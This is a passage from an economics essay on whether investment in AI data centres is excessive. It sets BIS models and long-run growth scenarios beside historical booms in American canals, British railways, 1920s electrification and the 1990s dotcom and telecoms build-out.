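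Workers benefit from the boom because wages rise, even though their share of total income falls, while the capital owners who financed it bear the losses from overpaying. The model has no banks or heavily indebted companies, so it leaves out the BIS's main concern, that losses could spread through defaults.

Caballero describes his figures as illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how much capital would be enough, or whether a trillion dollars of data centres comes close. The result also depends on wealthy savers accepting lower returns as they get richer. If they always demanded the same return, the economy would normally have only one long-run equilibrium, and a bubble would have no permanent effect. He does show, in a model where no company is trying to beat a rival, that investment can exceed what accurate forecasts would have supported and still leave a useful legacy.

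### Could AI produce its own growth?

All three models describe a boom lasting several years. Whether the investment pays off may also depend on how AI affects economic growth in the longer run, and the BIS considers four possibilities in its annual report.

In the first scenario, business as usual, output keeps growing at its historical rate of about 2% a year. In the second, AI permanently raises the growth rate by a fixed amount, which the BIS points out has not happened since the Industrial Revolution. In the third, AI becomes able to drive its own progress, growth accelerates, and the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. In the fourth, growth rises at first and then drops below 2%, because too few people can afford what AI produces.

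The third possibility is the strongest reason to doubt comparisons with railways or electricity. Railways carried goods more cheaply, but people still had to come up with new inventions, and the number of people who could do so limited how fast technology advanced. If AI can produce ideas, better AI can help create still better AI, and this limit may disappear.

At 2% a year, an economy doubles in about 35 years. If each doubling also doubled the growth rate, the next doubling would take about 17 years and the one after that about nine. All the doublings together would take only 70 years, at which point the formula gives infinite output. Something would stop the process before then, but economists disagree about what it would be and how soon.

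One possible limit on growth is the work that AI can't speed up. If AI can instantly do eight hours of a ten-hour research project, the project still takes two hours, and improving AI's part of the work won't make it any faster. The BIS cites Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that such weak links could hold back growth. It also cites Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who argue that economies are still limited in this way, but that this could change if AI became a close enough substitute for human labour.

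The other candidate is demand. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a BIS paper published in October, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Innovation in AI could then earn too little, because the consumer market that pays for it would be shrinking.

Suppose automation moves $100 of income from workers, who would have spent $95 of it, to capital owners, who spend $40. Consumer spending falls by $55. The owners may invest the rest in more data centres, which keeps builders and chipmakers busy for a time. But someone also has to buy the services those data centres provide. A company that foresees this may decide that automating the next task isn't worth the cost, so progress stalls even though the technology could go further.

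The incentive to automate resembles the race between hyperscalers. A company that replaces its workers keeps all the savings in wages, but every company that sells to consumers shares the loss of those workers' spending. The BIS cites work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who found that this can lead firms to automate more than they would if they decided together. Companies could therefore overinvest in automation even if they don't compete for the same customers.

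Caballero starts from the same shift of income towards people who save more, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, their saving makes capital cheaper and supports a larger stock of it. His economy can always use what its machines produce, and the return on AI depends on technology, whereas innovators in Rungcharoenkitkul's model depend on consumers having money to spend. Taxing the owners and paying the money to workers would weaken both effects.

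### Why the efficient level is so uncertain

Estimating overinvestment means comparing what companies spend with what they should spend, and the right amount depends on which of these futures occurs. In *AI and the global economy*, a July bulletin, BIS economists (2026) still described productivity gains as "uncertain and uneven" across countries and industries.

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a productivity jump in each of two years, which implies a one-in-four chance of no jumps and a one-in-four chance of two. If the required return stays the same, each jump multiplies the efficient amount of AI capital by 2.7, so two jumps multiply it by 7.3. By comparison, the BIS's baseline estimate for the effect of racing is a factor of 1.5.

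Great success would also raise the cost of capital, which complicates its effect on the efficient level of investment. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a future with such large and unpredictable booms raises the interest rate on safe assets by about half a percentage point, and the extra return that shareholders demand for taking risks by about three points. If investors wanted 8.5% a year instead of 5%, a promise of $100 in ten years would be worth $44 today instead of $61. Data centres that take a long time to pay for themselves would become harder to justify.

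The BIS simulations run to 2060, and the gloomy scenario begins with faster growth, so a data centre built in 2026 might earn back its cost long before weak demand became a problem. A company could also be right that AI will transform the economy in the 2040s and still lose money on chips that are obsolete by then.

Uncertainty about the future may also intensify the race. In Tullock's lottery, rivals spend in proportion to the prize, so a company that believes the winner will control self-improving AI has reason to spend many times more than one that expects a slightly better search engine. If all the rivals believe the winner will control self-improving AI and they are wrong, optimism will have increased their competitive spending, and both optimism and competition will have contributed to the losses.

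Suppose hyperscalers invest 50% more than their expected demand justifies, because each wants to beat the others. In the square-root example, the same investment would look exactly right if demand turned out 22% stronger than they expected, but about two and a half times as large as it should have been if demand turned out 22% weaker.

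## Historical cases: American canals in the 1830s and British railways in the 1840s

State governments supplied most of the money in the American canal boom, while private individuals paid for nearly all of Britain's railways, so "competition" might mean something different in each case. Whether the builders were in a contest like the firms in the BIS model depends on who funded them and what those funders hoped to gain.

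### The Erie Canal and its imitators

The BIS's canal data cover American construction in the 1830s, not the British canal mania of the 1790s. They come from *Canal Investment, 1815-1860* (1960), in which Cranmer compiled yearly spending from state documents and company reports. He estimated that Americans spent $195 million on more than 4,000 miles of canals between 1815 and 1860, and that state governments paid about 60% of this.

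New York began the 363-mile Erie Canal in 1817. Engerman and Sokoloff write in *Digging the Dirt at Public Expense* (2004) that the state built it largely because the project was too big for any private firm of the time. Its main purpose was to open western New York to settlement. Cranmer calls such canals "developmental" and points out that one could be worth building even if it never made a profit, because it raised the value of everything around it.

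The Erie Canal made a profit. New York had set aside a salt tax and a duty on auctions to pay the interest on its canal debt, but tolls were exceeding expectations even before the canal was finished. In 1826 the state was able to stop collecting its property tax. Other legislatures noticed, and Ohio and Pennsylvania soon began building their own canals.

This first wave of building peaked around 1829. The BIS comparison uses the second, larger wave, which began in 1836. The table shows Cranmer's estimates alongside the value of new state bonds from Kim and Wallis (2005), *The market for American state government bonds*. States used the bonds to pay for railways and banks as well as canals. All figures are in millions of dollars.

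| Year | Canal investment | Of which by states | New state bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1835 | 3.5 | 2.0 | – |
| 1836 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 1837 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 21 |
| 1838 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 35 |
| 1839 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 22 |
| 1840 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 19 |
| 1841 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 6 |
| 1842 | 3.1 | 2.6 | – |
| 1843 | 1.0 | 0.7 | – |

Canal investment quadrupled in five years and then fell by 93% in three. Harvey Segal, an economist who commented on Cranmer's paper, thought the true peak came in 1841. States short of cash paid their contractors late, so the payments Cranmer counted lagged behind construction.

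### Why the states borrowed so much

In *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (2004), Wallis, Sylla and Grinath found that more than half of the $198 million that states owed in 1841 dated from 1837 or later. They attribute the timing mainly to land prices and an obscure tax rule.

Western states had agreed not to tax land until five years after the federal government sold it. Indiana taxed 4.7 million acres in 1834. The federal government sold another 4.8 million acres there in the next two years, so the state knew that its tax base would roughly double by 1841. The assessed value per acre was also rising quickly. In January 1836, with tax revenue of about $50,000 a year, Indiana authorised $10 million of borrowing for a "Mammoth" system of canals, railways and roads. At the maximum permitted rate of 5%, annual interest could reach ten times the state's tax revenue.

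Indiana's planners forecast interest of $420,000 in 1842 and canal tolls of only $120,000, and relied on property taxes for much of the difference. But the assessed value of land fell from $8.23 an acre in 1837 to $3.73 in 1842. Wallis and colleagues calculate that if the value had stayed at $7.05, the state could have paid its interest and its ordinary expenses.

Indiana was less unlucky than that calculation suggests, because it was borrowing against a rise in land prices that its own building plans had helped to cause. Wallis (2001), in *The Property Tax as a Coordinating Device*, found that land values rose most between 1835 and 1837 in the counties due to get a canal or railway, and that these counties were also hit hardest by the collapse after 1839. When the building stopped, Indiana's debt lost some of its security.

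Pennsylvania's borrowing is harder to excuse. The state had expected tolls to pay its debts, and it borrowed to cover the interest until its system of canals and railways was ready. In 1835, with the system complete, tolls came to $684,000 and interest to $1.17 million. The state still put off a property tax and kept borrowing, and its debt grew from almost $25 million to over $36 million by 1842.

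### Was it a race between governments?

New York's success gave other states a reason to build, but they were racing each other only if one state's canal would take something from another's. The promoters of the Cincinnati and Whitewater Canal, a private company with state aid, did plan to connect it to a canal that Indiana was building and divert the traffic to Cincinnati. Pennsylvania and Maryland also built routes towards the west that competed with the Erie. But Pennsylvania started its system in 1826 and finished it in 1835, before the boom in the BIS comparison began.

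Many of the later canals would have brought other states more business. Indiana's Wabash and Erie Canal was meant to carry farm produce to Lake Erie, where much of it could continue along the Erie Canal and pay tolls to New York. In that case, the theory of free entry predicts too little investment. The land boom also explains, as a race with New York does not, why western states borrowed in 1836 rather than a decade earlier, when the Erie's success was already clear.

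Rivalry was fiercest within states. Southeastern Indiana already had access to the Ohio River and would gain nothing from a canal in the north, so for years its representatives and those of other regions blocked each other's plans. The Mammoth bill passed after it offered something to nearly every region.

Bargains like this can cause overinvestment even if every forecast is right. Suppose a state has ten regions that share all costs equally, and each could have a canal that costs $1 million and brings local benefits of $300,000. Each region wants its own canal because it pays only $100,000 towards it. If all ten canals are built, the state spends $10 million for benefits of $3 million. This waste arises without any competition for customers, because the other regions pay most of the cost of each canal.

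Indiana's legislators apparently understood the problem. They replaced a flat tax per acre with a tax on property value, so that places that gained most from a canal would pay more towards it. Wallis argues that this reform was as important to the compromise as spreading projects around the state. The new tax would have reduced the waste in the example, though a region would still have paid only part of the cost of its own canal.

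### The crises of 1837 and 1839

In May 1837 a financial panic led banks across the United States to stop exchanging their notes for coin. Canal investment nearly doubled that year, so a collapse in canal building can't have caused the panic. The economic historian Peter Temin credited state spending on canals and railways with helping to end the recession that followed.

A second crisis, in October 1839, began a depression that lasted until 1843. Wallis argues in *What Caused the Crisis of 1839?* that the crisis originated mainly in the United States, where states had borrowed enormous sums after 1836 and their projects in the west and south collapsed in the summer of 1839.

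The trouble started with how states sold their bonds. Indiana handed bonds to the Morris Canal and Banking Company of New Jersey, which promised to pay for them in instalments, but Indiana owed interest on them from the start. The company and other buyers stopped paying in the summer of 1839. Indiana was left without $3.4 million it had been promised, and construction had stopped throughout the state by the autumn. Illinois and Michigan had sold bonds in the same way and ran into similar problems.

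Other historians have blamed Britain, whose investors held much of the debt. Temin thought the Bank of England had caused the crisis by tightening credit. Esbitt, in *International Capital Flows and Domestic Economic Fluctuation*, attributes the long American deflation to the collapse of British money markets and of the cotton market in 1839. Nicholas Biddle, who ran the Bank of the United States until that year, traced the trouble back to a poor English harvest. Britain had to export gold to pay for grain, interest rates rose, and Americans could no longer sell their bonds there except at a great loss. (Biddle's bank had failed by the time he wrote this, and he was defending his record.)

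Kim and Wallis tested these explanations with the prices of state bonds that traded in both New York and London. A shock in one city took about two months to reach the other. In October 1839, and again in the winter of 1842, the New York market moved first. In the two years after the 1839 crisis, New York State's bonds yielded 6.9% in New York and 6.1% in London. The yield should have been higher in London if British investors had been the more reluctant lenders.

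This is good evidence that the trouble in the bond market began in America, but it doesn't show that falling canal investment caused the depression. Spending rose again in 1840, after the crisis, and most of the drop came in 1842. Segal dates the peak even later. The boom therefore ended too late to have started the depression, though its end could have prolonged it.

If the canal boom helped start the depression, it probably did so through land prices and banks. A third of the states' debt had gone into banks, many of which had lent against land. The Bank of the United States of Pennsylvania, the successor to Biddle's national bank, had taken bonds from Michigan and Mississippi on credit. It stopped redeeming its notes in October 1839 and closed in 1841. The damage to output may have been modest, since Temin argued that the crises of these years affected American prices much more than production.

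Eight states and the Territory of Florida defaulted in 1841 and 1842. Indiana defaulted before completing any of its canals or railways. The success of the Erie Canal had encouraged New York to enlarge it and back other projects, most of which turned out badly. The state avoided default only by halting all its building in March 1842 and bringing back the property tax. Ohio kept paying its debts, at interest rates of up to 10%, and finished its network, but most of its new canals never made a profit.

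The boom counts as overinvestment in the weak sense that returns disappointed. There is also some evidence of overinvestment in the second sense, investment based on forecasts that were too high. Indiana's planners assumed that property values would rise by 10% a year, although Wallis and colleagues say it is difficult to judge whether this was naive. Pennsylvania's borrowing after 1835 is harder to defend, because the state could already see that tolls would not cover its interest. There is little evidence that competition caused overinvestment, apart from a few canals meant to divert traffic. The BIS judges investment by commercial returns, which are a poor test of canals that governments built largely to make land more valuable.

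### Britain's railways

Britain's railways are a better test of the BIS's argument than the American canals, because private investors decided how much to spend on them. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the most detailed account of what those investors expected. Companies needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised each year shows how quickly enthusiasm spread. It approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, but only 8 in 1850. Companies never built some of these lines.

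Construction took several years, so spending did not peak until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, compared with a total government budget of about £50 million. Odlyzko's figures imply a national income of £500–600 million, so Britain was spending about 8% of its income on railways. The workforce building them was about twice the size of the British Army.

Railway shares doubled in value between 1843 and 1845 and collapsed over the rest of the decade, according to *Railway Mania* (2011). Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which were issued at £50, rose as high as £120 and were down to £20 by the end of 1849. For some years the company had paid a dividend of 10% of the issue price, or £5 a share. Someone who paid £120 would have earned only about 4% even if that dividend had lasted, and by 1849 Brontë doubted that there would be any dividend.

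British railways had revenue of £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on £60 million by about 1850, though they would probably have been content with £30 million because companies built a smaller network than planned. Revenue reached only £15 million in 1852, after growing by 14% a year, a rate that would be excellent in most industries. Reaching £60 million by then would have required growth of 39% a year.

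The £60 million was for a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles, or £2,000 to £3,000 a mile. The 2,400 miles open in 1845 earned £2,500 a mile. Investors were therefore assuming, knowingly or not, that a network about ten times as long would earn roughly as much per mile. This was unlikely, because companies had built many of the best routes first, and some of the new lines would take traffic from the old ones.

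### Rival lines and unpaid shares

A railway company might promote a line that looked unprofitable to bring passengers to its main route, or to keep a rival out of the district, much as the monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's model buys a patent to keep out a competitor. If the rival defended its own territory in the same way, both companies would end up with branches that neither would have built without the rivalry.

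A defensive branch line made a rival's case harder to argue, but it gave weaker protection than a patent because Parliament could still authorise another line beside it.

Companies competed partly in Parliament, where committees heard evidence for and against each scheme. They hired lawyers, engineers and "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods already travelling along a route to predict a railway's revenue. Companies could not recover these fees whether or not their scheme won, as in Tullock's lottery. At the height of the mania, an American commentator predicted that lawyers would profit from it more than anyone else, and Odlyzko thinks he was exactly right.

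The traffic takers' method also did not account for competition between railways. If two companies each planned a line between the same towns and counted the same 1,000 passengers a day, each forecast could be accurate for a line without a rival, but the combined forecast would be double the actual traffic. Rivalry and excessive optimism are hard to separate in such a case, because overlooking rivals made investors too optimistic.

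Odlyzko (2016) calls Britain's railway building competitive and "admittedly wasteful", but adds that central planning in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because hardly anyone understood how railways affected the economy. A monopolist or a ministry would therefore not easily have found the efficient level of investment. The total mileage also doesn't show how many lines companies built to defend their territory, so the share of the waste that came from rivalry remains unknown.

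The way companies sold shares made it easy to commit too much money. A buyer paid only a deposit at first, then paid the rest in instalments, known as calls, when the company needed cash. If the deposit on a £50 share was £5, an investor with £100 could take twenty shares and would double the money if each share rose by £5. But the investor had promised to pay a further £900, and many investors hoped to sell before the calls came.

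The calls continued for years, and shareholders who lacked the cash had to sell something, often other railway shares, which pushed prices down further. The Times and James Wilson of The Economist had already warned in the autumn of 1845 that calls would depress share prices and disrupt the money market. They were right, but Odlyzko thinks the most influential critics misunderstood the danger. Shareholders could blame falling prices on a temporary shortage of cash and overlook the lack of passengers.

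Calls also kept construction going after the enthusiasm had gone. Railway investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845. By then companies had spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than abandoning them.

### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko argues that investors could have done the calculation, since the revenue figures were public and it needed only simple arithmetic. Yet educated people such as Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill bought shares, which he calls a collective hallucination. However, the £60 million figure is his own reconstruction, and few investors seem to have thought about total revenue at all, so his criticism is really that they failed to ask an obvious question.

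Investors in the 1840s had some reason for confidence. Britain had been through a smaller railway mania in the 1830s, which Odlyzko describes in *This time is different* (2010) as wildly speculative and yet profitable for investors. Share prices crashed then too, but within a few years the lines were doing well, and the traffic takers' forecasts had proved remarkably accurate. Anyone who sold in the crash of 1837 would have regretted it, and probably drew the wrong lesson for 1845. The BIS leaves this boom out of its comparison, although it involved real investment equivalent, as a share of the economy, to about $2 trillion in the United States of 2010.

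Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, judges the investors less harshly. He found that they successfully forecast short-term changes in dividends but not longer-term ones, and that they acted rationally on their expectations. Such short-sightedness can be very costly. Suppose a share pays £5 a year and investors want a return of 5%. If they expect the dividend to last for ever, they will pay £100. If it instead falls to £2 after two years, the share was worth only about £46, even though they forecast the first two years correctly.

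Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, studied records of who bought railway shares and found very few naive investors. Railway insiders invested large amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. This is strong evidence against the old story that promoters cheated the public, since the people who knew the industry best seem to have made the same mistake.

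Investors might also have lost money without making a mistake. When railways were still a small experiment, their failure would have hurt few people. Once the whole economy depended on them, shareholders could no longer avoid the risk by owning other assets, so they would have demanded a higher return and share prices would have fallen. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, looked for this effect in daily share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence of it.

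Odlyzko and Campbell disagree less than their language suggests. Campbell asks whether share prices made sense given the dividends people expected, while Odlyzko asks whether a network of that size could ever have earned enough. Prices can follow dividends closely for years while companies plan far too many lines. Both accept that investors got the longer term wrong, but they differ on how much blame the investors deserve. Odlyzko seems to have the better argument, because the warnings were public and the best routes were visibly running out, though the right calculation is always easier to make in hindsight.

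### The crisis of 1847

The BIS says that the reversal in railway investment induced a recession, but Britain's severe commercial crisis of 1847 also had other causes. The potato crop failed in 1845 and 1846 and grain was scarce, so merchants imported food and the country paid for part of it in gold. An Act of 1844 tied the Bank of England's banknotes to its gold reserves, which left it less able to lend when people most wanted cash. When grain prices fell in the summer of 1847, many merchants who had bought at peak prices went bankrupt. The panic eased in October after the government allowed the Bank to exceed its legal limit on banknotes.

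Railway investment was at its peak that year, so a fall in spending can't have started the crisis. Canal spending likewise fell too late to have started the American depression. Railways could instead have contributed by spending too much. Shareholders were withdrawing savings to meet calls of tens of millions of pounds while merchants were trying to borrow to pay for grain, and both drew on the same limited supply of money. Either a good harvest or a smaller railway programme might have prevented the panic. Whether the harvest or the railway spending was more important can't be determined from the timing alone.

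The BIS's explanation fits the next few years better. Construction had employed a huge number of labourers, and much of that work disappeared as companies finished or abandoned their lines. The decline was gradual, though, because shareholders were still paying for lines that Parliament had approved years earlier.

In 1855 The Economist wrote that Britain's railways were an honour to the country but that "commercially, they are great failures". By 1905 they were earning £109 million a year, and in the early 1920s the network reached about 24,000 miles, within the range that investors in the 1840s had expected it to reach by 1851. This later growth did not help the shareholders who had sold at the bottom, but Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania benefited the economy as a whole.

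The railway mania is much stronger evidence than the canals for the second meaning of overinvestment, because investors had figures that should have lowered their forecasts. It also gives some support to the third meaning, because rival schemes duplicated each other and companies spent heavily on fighting in Parliament. But a single company that shared the investors' expectation of £60 million in revenue would also have built far too much for its shareholders.

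## Historical cases: electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom and telecoms boom of the 1990s

By the 1920s most American electricity companies had no competitor in their own towns, so they had less reason than the railways of 1845 to build for fear of losing customers. The internet and telecoms companies of the late 1990s faced competitors, and many of their backers believed only the first company in each market would prosper. The dotcom and telecoms boom looks the most like the contest in the BIS model of the four booms in the BIS comparison.

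### Electric motors and factories

Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to fit the building around the shafts and keep them turning even when only a few machines were in use.

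Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. The bigger savings came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and nearly 80% by 1929.

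David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, argues that factories were slow to electrify partly because owners didn't want to scrap plants that still worked, and many waited until they needed a new building. He attributes about half of the acceleration in US manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to electrification, so the boom came just as industrial customers were starting to benefit from electricity. The share of American homes with electricity also rose, from about a third in 1920 to about two-thirds in 1930.

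### Utilities with no local rival

In the 1880s and 1890s many cities let several electricity companies string wires along the same streets. Samuel Insull took charge of a small Chicago company in 1892 and bought up its rivals. He argued that each area should have a single supplier and that the state should regulate its prices. By the 1920s most states had adopted some version of this system.

A single supplier could also manage with fewer power stations. Suppose a factory district needs 10 megawatts by day and 2 in the evening, while a residential district needs 2 by day and 10 in the evening. Two companies serving one district each need 10 megawatts of capacity apiece, or 20 in total. One company serving both needs only 12. Mergers of this kind reduced the investment the industry needed, whereas a race would have increased it.

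Regulation may have given utilities another reason to overbuild, even where they had no competitors. Suppose a regulator lets a company earn 8% a year on its assets, and the company can raise money at 6%. A new $10 million power station adds $200,000 a year to its profit even if customers hardly need it, provided the regulator lets the company raise its prices to pay for it. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson analysed this incentive in 1962.

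Companies competed to own utilities. Most buyers were holding companies, which own shares in other companies and often produce nothing themselves. By 1932 eight of them controlled almost three-quarters of the private electricity industry. But if a holding company pays $15 million for a utility that cost $10 million to build, it may well have overpaid, but the extra $5 million goes to the previous owners and not into new power stations.

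Insull's group, which supplied customers in more than 30 states, got into such a fight. In 1928 he learned that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, had been buying large stakes in his companies. Insull set up two investment companies to keep control, and in 1930 he bought Eaton's shares for about $56 million, partly with borrowed money. Insull and Eaton did compete, but for control of companies that already existed.

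The group was also fragile because it had borrowed at several levels. Suppose a local utility earns $6 million a year and pays $4 million to its lenders, which leaves $2 million for its shareholders. A holding company owns all the shares and owes $900,000 a year on its own debts, so it keeps $1.1 million. If the utility's earnings fall by a fifth, to $4.8 million, it can still pay its lenders, but it has only $800,000 left for the holding company, which is too little to cover the holding company's debts.

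Insull's main holding company failed in 1932, and its shareholders lost nearly everything. Most of the local utilities, including the one in Chicago, kept supplying power.

### Electricity and the slump after 1929

The BIS graph is little help in judging how much electricity contributed to the Depression. According to the BIS's notes, its line for the "roaring 20s" shows all private fixed investment in the United States, which would include houses, shops and car factories as well as power stations.

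Construction spending by electricity companies peaked at less than $1 billion a year, when private fixed investment was about $15 billion and the country's output was about $100 billion. If all their building had stopped at once, the direct loss would have been under 1% of output, whereas real output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Including factories' own motors and the makers of electrical equipment would raise the figure, but probably not enough to account for the fall. The companies' construction spending also held up until 1930, after the Depression had begun.

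Electricity did better than other industries in the Depression, which is some evidence that utilities had not built far more capacity than customers wanted. Electricity production fell by about 14% between 1929 and 1932, while manufacturing output fell by almost half, and by 1935 Americans were using more electricity than before the crash. Economists usually blame the Depression more on tight monetary policy, bank failures and the gold standard than on overinvestment in electricity. The collapse of the holding companies did destroy savings, so it may have made the slump somewhat worse.

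Buyers of holding-company shares earned disappointing returns and had evidently been too optimistic about what the shares were worth. Their mistake was mostly to overvalue existing companies. There is little sign that rivalry led utilities to build too many power stations, so electrification is a poor precedent for the BIS's argument about competition.

### Computers and software in the 1990s

Most of the investment in the dotcom boom came from ordinary businesses and telephone companies, rather than the internet start-ups people remember. Doms (2004), in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, calculated that American businesses spent $131.5 billion on computers, software and communications equipment in 1990 and $401.6 billion in 2000. Spending fell by 17% in 2001.

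Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared this spending with predictions from the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. The model estimates how much equipment profit-maximising companies should want, given the cost of owning it. Computer prices fell by about 15% a year in the first half of the 1990s and 21% a year in the second half, so the model predicted a large rise in investment even without any exuberance. For 1994 to 1998, it predicted growth of 24.4% a year after adjusting for prices, and actual growth was 25.2%.

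In 1998, investment was about 6% above the level the model predicted. The gap widened to roughly 11% in 1999, when investment grew by 20.5% rather than the predicted 14.7%. In 2001 the model predicted a rise of 7.9%, but investment fell by 7.8%.

An excess of 11% is much smaller than the BIS working paper's 50% estimate for AI, but the two figures measure different things. The Federal Reserve's model compares what companies bought with what prices and demand would justify. It does not distinguish between computers bought to serve customers better and computers bought to take customers from a competitor.

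Productivity growth also suggests that the money wasn't generally wasted. Output per hour grew by 1.4% a year between 1973 and 1995, then by 3.1% a year until the end of 2003. Growth was above 4% a year after 2000, when the boom was over. Doms reasons that productivity should have suffered if companies had bought a lot of useless equipment, but he admits that the test isn't conclusive because many other things affect productivity.

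There is little evidence of overinvestment, in any sense, outside telecoms and the start-ups. Some companies replaced equipment early because they feared old software would fail on 1 January 2000, but by Doms's figures this accounted for less than 3% of hardware and software spending even in 1998, the peak year.

### Internet start-ups and the race to be first

Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, put nearly $18 billion into American start-ups outside health care and biotechnology in 1998 and nearly $98 billion in 2000. Many of them followed a strategy known as "Get Big Fast", which Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) describe in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*. A start-up would spend heavily on advertising and capacity before it made any profit, aiming to win most of the customers and become so large that later entrants could not catch up.

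This plan could make sense in a market with strong network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join. An auction site with ten times as many buyers attracts more sellers, who attract still more buyers. An online pet shop benefits much less, because a customer gains very little when other people buy dog food from the same site.

In 1999 the venture capitalist Timothy Halley told *Business Week* that being first was great and being second was pretty good, but "number three is why bother". His remark is direct evidence that investors held the belief the BIS suspects may be driving AI investment. The histories of the canals and railways contain nothing as explicit.

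The online grocer Webvan took the same approach to home delivery. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, contrasts Webvan with FreshDirect, a New York grocer that expanded slowly and worked on its costs before trying other cities.

Goldfarb and colleagues use a model of herding to explain how so many investors could have made the same mistake. A venture capitalist sees others back large, fast-growing start-ups and infers that they have information supporting that choice. After enough of these deals, each new investor copies the others, even if his own information about a start-up suggests that it should be smaller and grow more slowly. The belief in large, fast-growing start-ups can last as long as nobody knows whether the early deals have made money.

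After Christmas 1998, the press judged online shops by their sales and customer numbers, and most met or beat expectations. A year later, sales had doubled or trebled, but journalists and investors were asking about profits. The Nasdaq share index, which included many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost 77% of its value by September 2002.

*From Investor Fantasy to Regulatory Nightmare* also argues that the bubble formed in technology shares, and not somewhere else, because investors misunderstood network economics. If so, they raced to be first because they wrongly expected to win dominant positions that many of these markets were never going to offer.

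### Too many start-ups or too few?

Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that too few companies entered during the dotcom boom, although one might expect too many if rivalry caused overinvestment. They studied start-ups that had sent business plans to one venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002, and followed them until 2004. Almost half survived for five years. That is lower than the rate for new manufacturers, about two-thirds, but at least as high as the rate for young companies in other new industries.

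They argue that "Get Big Fast" discouraged people with more modest plans. Someone who could have run a small, profitable website might not have tried, because they were told that only the largest would survive. Venture capitalists might have refused to fund it for the same reason. When the strategy failed, investors stopped funding internet companies almost entirely, so the smaller businesses missed their chance again.

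The industry could have had too few companies and still spent too much. Suppose a market has room for six small online shops that invest $5 million each, or $30 million in total. If everyone believes that only the biggest can survive, two companies may invest $50 million each while the other founders stay out. The market then has four companies too few and $70 million too much investment.

They also found that start-ups that received money from private investors were no more likely to survive than those that didn't, and that the amount made no difference. This supports the same reading, because large sums should have helped if being big early had been decisive. The survival rate is weaker evidence for the theory, because a tiny website can stay open for years without earning much, and the sample includes only founders who were looking for venture capital.

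Early dotcom investors did well. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study by Hendershott, who found that a dollar of venture capital invested in dotcoms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Nearly all of the gain came from a handful of companies that investors had backed by 1997. Later investors seem to have overinvested because their forecasts were too high. Some of their money also went into wasteful rivalry, especially advertising, much of which would only have moved customers from one site to another.

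Start-ups, however, accounted for little of the equipment boom, and the telephone companies spent far more. Doms estimated, using two rough methods, that start-ups contributed between 4.5% and 6.5% of the rise in technology investment.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Listed American telecoms companies increased capital expenditure from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom makes sense only in light of new technology and new rules, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened local telephone markets to competition. Engineers were also learning to send many signals down one glass fibre, using a different colour of light for each.

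Many companies relied on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko later traced discussion of it to the telecoms company WorldCom and its internet subsidiary UUNet. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in 1998. In 2000, the head of Level 3, one of the largest new network builders, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up.

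Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, found that traffic had grown this fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but had since roughly doubled each year. Traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold over four years, compared with about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days.

As with the railways, anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, then by the end of 2000 each of 500 million users would have needed 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people's modems could handle at most 28,000 bits per second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

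Internet traffic also took up only about a tenth of long-distance bandwidth in the United States at the end of 1997. Telephone calls and private data lines took up the rest and grew much more slowly, so total demand rose only about fourfold in the next four years.

Some builders hoped that cheap capacity would create its own demand. Odlyzko's data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, suggest that this happened only slowly. In December 1998 SWITCH tripled the capacity of a badly congested link to the United States. Traffic briefly grew a little faster, then went back to roughly doubling each year. In the BIS model, such unresponsive demand makes overinvestment worse.

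The false statistic intensified the race. Odlyzko points out that if the internet really grew 16-fold every year, the first company to arrive might have an unbeatable advantage, and no price would seem too high. Because optimism worked through competition, it would be artificial to divide the blame between them.

### Building the same network many times

Doms compares the fibre builders to companies in a patent race, each hoping to finish its network before the others. Chicago and Minneapolis each had about five long-distance companies in 1990 and about twenty by 2000. Gerena of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports that companies in Washington dug up the streets to lay cable beside cable a rival had laid the month before, until the mayor suspended the digging.

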